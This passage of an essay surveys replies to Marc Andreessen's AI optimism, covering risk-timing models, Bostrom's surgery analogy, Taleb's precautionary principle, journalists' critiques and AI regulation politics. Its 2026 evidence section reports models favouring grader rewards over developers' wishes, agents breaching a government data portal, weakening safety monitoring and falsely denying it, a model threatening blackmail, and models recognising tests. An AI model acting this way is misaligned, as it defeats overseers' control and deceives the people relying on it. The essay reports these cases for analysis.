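The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with buying more things. Jones assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people grow richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner should stop when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, here 10% divided by 1%, or ten.

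How long the planner uses AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (a risk-aversion coefficient of one), the planner uses AI for 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold, and humanity runs a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefit shrinks faster, with a coefficient of two, the planner stops after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. Economists regard both assumptions as reasonable, so the model does not determine how much risk to accept.

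Jones's results are closer to Andreessen's position when AI also cures disease, because the planner is then weighing lives against lives and accepts much more risk. But in the basic model the danger stays at 1% a year however long people wait, so a pause has no safety benefit. Houlden added progress on safety in a 2024 extension, also called *The AI Dilemma*. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause became the best choice in some cases.

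Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, the technology makes many industries more productive, but it may turn out to be dangerous, and industries that have adopted it cannot easily stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up if no disaster occurs.

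They also found that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits. Waiting then preserves the option of avoiding a larger loss. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. The result is weaker if people can learn about the dangers only by using the technology widely, which is close to what Andreessen believes.

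### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread concern about AI and extinction with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes an argument similar to Andreessen's, except that he takes the danger seriously. He compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is dangerous too.

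Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it still increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

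The 97% figure is based on averages. At a risk just below that level, everyone would almost certainly die, but the small chance of an enormously long life would make up for it in the average. Few people would take that risk. Bostrom goes on to models that allow for such caution, and these favour longer waits.

He also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Suppose it removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. His basic formula then gives these results:

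- If the risk starts at 5%, launch at once.
- If it starts at 20%, wait about eight months.
- If it starts at 50%, wait a little over nine years.

In each case, the rule is to launch once the risk is below about 19%. Below that level, another year of research would reduce the risk by less than people's chance of dying from ordinary causes during that year.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test that system directly. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Andreessen could cite much of this in support of his case, but not Bostrom's conclusion that a deliberate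 delay often saves lives.

Critics object mainly to what Bostrom leaves out. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On the LessWrong forum, one commenter predicted that people would quote the paper's surgery metaphor in favour of speed and forget the assumptions behind it. A reply defending the paper said that counting only existing people was one element of a wider view and not necessarily the correct one. Whom to count matters a great deal, because Bostrom had argued in 2003 that if future generations count equally, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

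### Precaution only against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) rejects this kind of weighing for the worst risks. Nassim Taleb, a former trader best known for writing about rare, extreme events, and his co-authors defend a strong version of the principle, with near-certainty as the standard of proof. They apply it only to "ruin", meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. For local or recoverable harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

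Taleb and colleagues argue mainly that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. A society that takes a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, and after 50,000 times the chance is over 99%. No later gain can make up for ruin, because nobody is left to enjoy it. To Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis in advance, they reply that when the harm is extinction, the decisive evidence arrives too late to use, so greater uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

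Taleb and colleagues do not think the precautionary principle rules out nuclear power. Its dangers are serious but well studied, and an accident at one plant does not spread across the world, so they recommend careful cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of it. They would apply the principle to large amounts, partly because some waste stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, but they do not say what amount counts as large. The 1,000 American reactors that Andreessen wanted might or might not qualify. Taleb and colleagues would forbid genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and crossbreed beyond anyone's control. Quiggin thinks early caution helped to vindicate those crops.

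The arithmetic of ruin assumes that the danger stays about the same each time. If every attempt is half as risky as the one before, the total risk never exceeds twice the risk of the first attempt. The larger problem is that Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any benefit. Refusing a technology can also leave a small chance of ruin, for instance from a pandemic or an asteroid that the technology could have stopped. With infinite harm possible on both sides, the rule gives no answer, and people have to compare the probabilities.

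## How did AI safety writers and journalists answer him on AI?

Delaying AI could save lives or lead to more deaths, depending largely on how dangerous AI is. In several of the sharpest replies to Andreessen, writers challenge his main reason for dismissing the danger, which is that AI is not alive and so cannot want anything.

### The "category error" argument

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI" on 13 June 2023, in response to "Why AI Will Save the World", which had come out a week earlier. Wikipedia's article on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* mistakenly describes Patel's essay as a response to the manifesto, which came out four months later, in October. The article also says Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter after the response.

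Patel calls it "obviously false" that people completely control any system they build, and thinks a hacker like Andreessen should know better. He points out that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. The reactor had no wishes of its own, but its operators still lost control of it. The comparison is a good answer to Andreessen's assurance that people own and control AI. It doesn't establish that an AI system would work against people in pursuit of some aim, an idea Andreessen dismissed as superstition.

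Critics point to how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but the developers of a large language model run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well on some measure. They choose the measure, but they don't write the strategy the model ends up using. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that when a model threatens a reporter with blackmail, its creators therefore cannot find the faulty line and correct it.

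A system also doesn't need to be alive to behave as if it had a goal. A chess program has no feelings about winning, but it reliably defends its king, and its opponent does well to assume that it is trying to win. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a venture investor who shares many of Andreessen's hopes mocked his "not alive" argument, suggesting a prize for fitting so many questionable assumptions into one short sentence. Andreessen was still urging people to think of AI as code in Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*.

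Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, focused more on explaining why an intelligent man would make the argument than on refuting it. He called Andreessen's case "bizarrely poor" and guessed that Andreessen thinks of progress as a single dial that raises or lowers everything together, including housing, energy, medicine and AI. On that view, anyone who warns about AI is turning the dial down for everything, so the warning has to be fought whatever its merits.

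Mowshowitz partly agrees. He would turn such a dial as high as it goes, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He proposed a trade in which safety advocates would campaign harder for building and energy, and advocates of progress would stop making bad arguments about extinction. His theory would explain why Andreessen treats reactors and AI as one case, but it is a guess about motives, like Andreessen's remarks about cults, and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

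### Evidence from 2026

Researchers now have direct evidence that training can give a model aims its developers did not choose. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader scoring its answers would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

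AI agents have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its own agents, Fortune reported that month. In one, an agent breached an Australian government health data portal. A few days later, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so.

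This evidence counts heavily against the claim that software cannot pursue unintended aims. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. Højmark and colleagues instilled the conflicting beliefs on purpose, in models without safety training. None of the agents in these three cases set out to hurt anyone, and people found out and could respond. OpenAI thought the monitoring cases might be harmless over-persistence, though it said it had no satisfying explanation. To cause human extinction, an AI system would also need to be able to defeat every human attempt to stop it, and to have an aim that doing so would serve. Andreessen could accept all the 2026 findings and still think extinction very unlikely, but he would need a different argument from the one about toasters.

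### What would count as a test?

Andreessen also asked for a testable hypothesis and a way to know when "we are getting into a danger zone". Researchers can't test extinction directly, but they can test the steps that would have to come before it. Højmark and colleagues tested one of those steps, and their test could have produced the opposite result.

AI companies test for dangerous abilities too. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover the use of AI for catastrophic cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Such policies list abilities that call for stronger safeguards, which roughly answers Andreessen's question about the danger zone.

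Anthropic had to apply its policy in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule that out from its tests. It released the model with tighter security and filters on certain questions, and described the step as precautionary. This reasoning was close to the "You can't prove it won't happen!" that Andreessen mocks, but the company followed the weak version of the precautionary principle, adding safeguards without withholding the product.

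Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so behaving well in these tests does not prove they will behave well elsewhere. But Andreessen would be right to complain if safety advocates treated every failed test as a warning and every passed test as possible deception, because no result could then refute their theory.

His own forecast also fails his standard. In the June essay, published on a16z's website, he wrote that if people put their effort into defensive AI, there is "no question a world infused with AI will be much safer". He gives no measure of safety and no date, so nobody could prove him wrong. A testable version might predict fewer deaths from terrorism or smaller losses from computer crime by 2035.

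He also doesn't apply the standard to censorship, where he calls the slippery slope "an inevitability". He may be right, but he is warning of a serious future harm and wants people to act before it arrives.

### Who are the Bootleggers?

More evidence supports Andreessen's argument that AI regulation serves the largest companies. Three weeks before the June essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Rules can favour big companies even when nobody intends it. A rule that costs $5 million a year to follow takes half of a start-up's $10 million budget, but 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion.

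Europe's 2018 privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, seems to have had this effect. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside firms that websites use for services such as advertising and analytics. After the law took effect, websites dropped about 15% of these firms, mostly smaller ones, and market concentration rose 17%. Fortune wrote that experts would quibble with the details of Andreessen's banking example, but that the same giants undeniably still dominate Wall Street.

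The fight over a California bill in 2024 fits his model badly. The bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly every start-up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and so did a16z. Anthropic eventually said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. If the big companies were the Bootleggers, most of them were opposing rules that, on his model, would have protected them. a16z's reply was that liability for what other people did with a model would discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would hurt the start-ups that build on them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

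The other reply is that if readers should discount what paid AI safety experts say, they should also discount Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, a16z, earns money when AI companies grow quickly. In December 2023 a16z led an investment of about €385 million in Mistral, a French developer of open models. In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, the podcaster Harry Stebbings said a16z manages more than $90 billion. Most people at safety organisations have far less at stake. These financial interests don't show that either Andreessen or the people whose salaries he mentions are wrong.

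### Is the China argument precautionary?

Andreessen's warning about Chinese dominance of AI works well on officials. He said his AI policy conversations in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*).

The argument has much the same structure as the precautionary reasoning he rejects elsewhere. The harm would be grave and hard to reverse, nobody can show in advance that it will happen, and he wants governments to act now because proof would come too late. He offers no test that would show the danger was smaller than he thinks.

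Andreessen has some evidence about the Chinese government's intentions, since it already uses AI for surveillance and censorship. He also wants to meet the risk by building more, whereas precaution usually means holding back. But the weak form of the principle is about acting under uncertainty, and building can be a precaution, as when a country stockpiles vaccines against a pandemic that may never come.

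Andreessen accepts this reasoning for China but rejects it for AI itself because he finds Chinese dominance plausible and a hostile AI absurd. That is a judgement about probabilities, and it doesn't depend on the precautionary principle being immoral.

Patel replied that if China won the AI race, much of the harm would come from its probable neglect of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If so, Western developers who neglected alignment in order to win would cause much of the harm the race was meant to prevent. Patel may have underrated the Chinese government, because a ruling party that censors its citizens has strong reasons to want AI it can control. That would also weaken the case for hurrying, since a Chinese win would then be less harmful.

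Andreessen says he is proposing the strategy Ronald Reagan used to win the Cold War. Reagan built up American arms, but in 1987 he also signed a treaty under which both sides destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other inspect the results. The June plan contains nothing similar. In it, Andreessen also asks for open-source AI without regulatory barriers, and anyone in China can download an open model. Chinese companies also release open models that Americans can use, as Andreessen acknowledged in January 2025 when he called one from DeepSeek "a profound gift to the world".

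### Technology enthusiasts who part with him on AI

Many of Andreessen's critics like technology about as much as he does. The statistician Nate Silver went through the manifesto and agreed with 84% of its statements, but he treats catastrophe from AI as a serious possibility in his 2024 book *On the Edge*.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias had spent months drafting an article against the belief that because technology has been good overall, each new technology must be good. He kept abandoning it because he worried that nobody really believed this. After Andreessen published the manifesto, Yglesias finished the article and published it in Slow Boring as *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*. His counterexample is fentanyl, which drug makers have become far more productive at manufacturing and distributing. He is confident that techno-optimists in San Francisco would agree that this has been bad.

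Yglesias mostly sides with Andreessen on nuclear power. He blames activists of the 1970s for regulations that made reactors uneconomic, and he quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who compared giving society cheap, abundant energy to giving "an idiot child a machine gun". But Yglesias still sees a need for some nuclear regulation, since somebody has to store the waste and keep weapons off the market. On AI, he asks readers to imagine that aliens with advanced technology will arrive tomorrow. Most people would be excited but also frightened, and the history of the Americas after 1492 gives them reason to be afraid.

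One of Yglesias's readers objected that techno-optimists don't think all technology is good; they think activists and officials are bad at deciding which technologies to allow. That is a better position than the one Yglesias attacks, and it fits Andreessen's complaints about bureaucracy. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that any slowing of AI causes deaths, which implies that no slowdown could be justified.

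Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, answered the manifesto in October 2023 with an essay called "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century". He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants human values to guide its direction.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered the fullest alternative to Andreessen's view in "My techno-optimism" (November 2023). Buterin agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. He makes an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind that outpaces ours, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10%.

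Buterin bases his remedy on a distinction between technologies that make it easier to attack and those that make it easier to defend. Vaccines, air filtration and secure software protect people without giving anyone power over them. He wants society to speed up defensive technologies first, so that it is better protected by the time more dangerous ones arrive. He calls the approach d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

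Andreessen also wants AI for defence, so the two men disagree mainly about what to build first. Andreessen would build everything at once and trust defenders to keep up, whereas Buterin doubts that the market will produce enough defence unaided. In January 2025 Buterin also proposed creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. His plan to prioritise defence depends on being able to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. This is difficult with AI because a system that finds flaws in software helps both the people repairing it and the people breaking in.

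### The press reaction

Several journalists thought the list of enemies spoiled a reasonable argument. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) says Andreessen could have made a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself. Instead he attacked "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", although his firm has a written code of ethics and he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. Axios took the quotation marks around the terms to mean that he objects to good ideas taken too far. It worried that less scrupulous people would use his argument as cover.

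Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, shares Andreessen's faith in innovation. But in Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), he criticizes Andreessen for treating people who ask about concentrated power, or about who is left behind, as enemies of progress. Masnick thinks ignoring those questions limits growth. Gideon Lichfield, then editor in chief of WIRED, thought Andreessen's June essay made AI's benefits sound far too easy to obtain.

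Other critics read the manifesto as political. Andreessen describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes both claims. In The New York Times, Ezra Klein called the outlook "reactionary futurism" and argued that it is really about a society that was once brave and has gone soft. Elizabeth Spiers, also in the Times, saw a vision of a technological elite ruling everyone else.

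The text partly supports Klein. Andreessen paraphrases an older manifesto on the beauty of struggle and names its author, the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, among his patron saints. Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. But a reader can object to Andreessen's admiration for Marinetti and still agree with him about nuclear reactors.

Some of the reaction was about tone. Roberts (2023), an editor at Fortune, found the manifesto's style more notable than its substance. His colleague Rachyl Jones (2023), in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*, observed that Sam Altman made similar points the same week with far less outcry. Gizmodo titled its review *Marc Andreessen Is Wrong About Everything*.

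Andreessen also had admirers. Pethokoukis said he had yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagreed with. Noah Smith hoped, in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, that it would shake people out of the gloom of the 2010s. A guest writer in Daily Maverick's *We’re not all going to die* found the June essay "refreshing and convincing" after a run of AI pessimism. Ben Thompson said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* that he generally agreed with the essay's view of AI. The blog Jabberwocking said Andreessen expresses himself in the most annoying way possible, but that everyone should hope he is right.

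### Campaign money and the calls to slow down

Since 2025 a16z has backed its views on AI regulation with campaign money. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million in commitments. The committee supports candidates who want one set of federal rules in place of separate state laws. The first candidate it publicly targeted was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had sponsored a state law on AI safety.

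Its organisers copied a method that cryptocurrency companies, with a16z among the main donors, had used in the 2024 elections. According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Silicon Valley political consultants think the 2024 effort "basically worked" and that a second one probably would too. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

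Andreessen's message has changed little. In April 2026 he argued that utopians and doomers both overestimate how quickly AI will change the world (a16z, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*). In May he predicted that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). In June he named regulation among the biggest barriers to progress (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*).

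A month later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

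Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Andreessen made the same argument in 2023, and the leading companies' chief executives are asking for rules, which is the pattern he told readers to watch for. The employees' letter fits that pattern less well, because its signatories earn their living from the development they want to slow, and many AI company employees hold shares that would probably lose value if it slowed.
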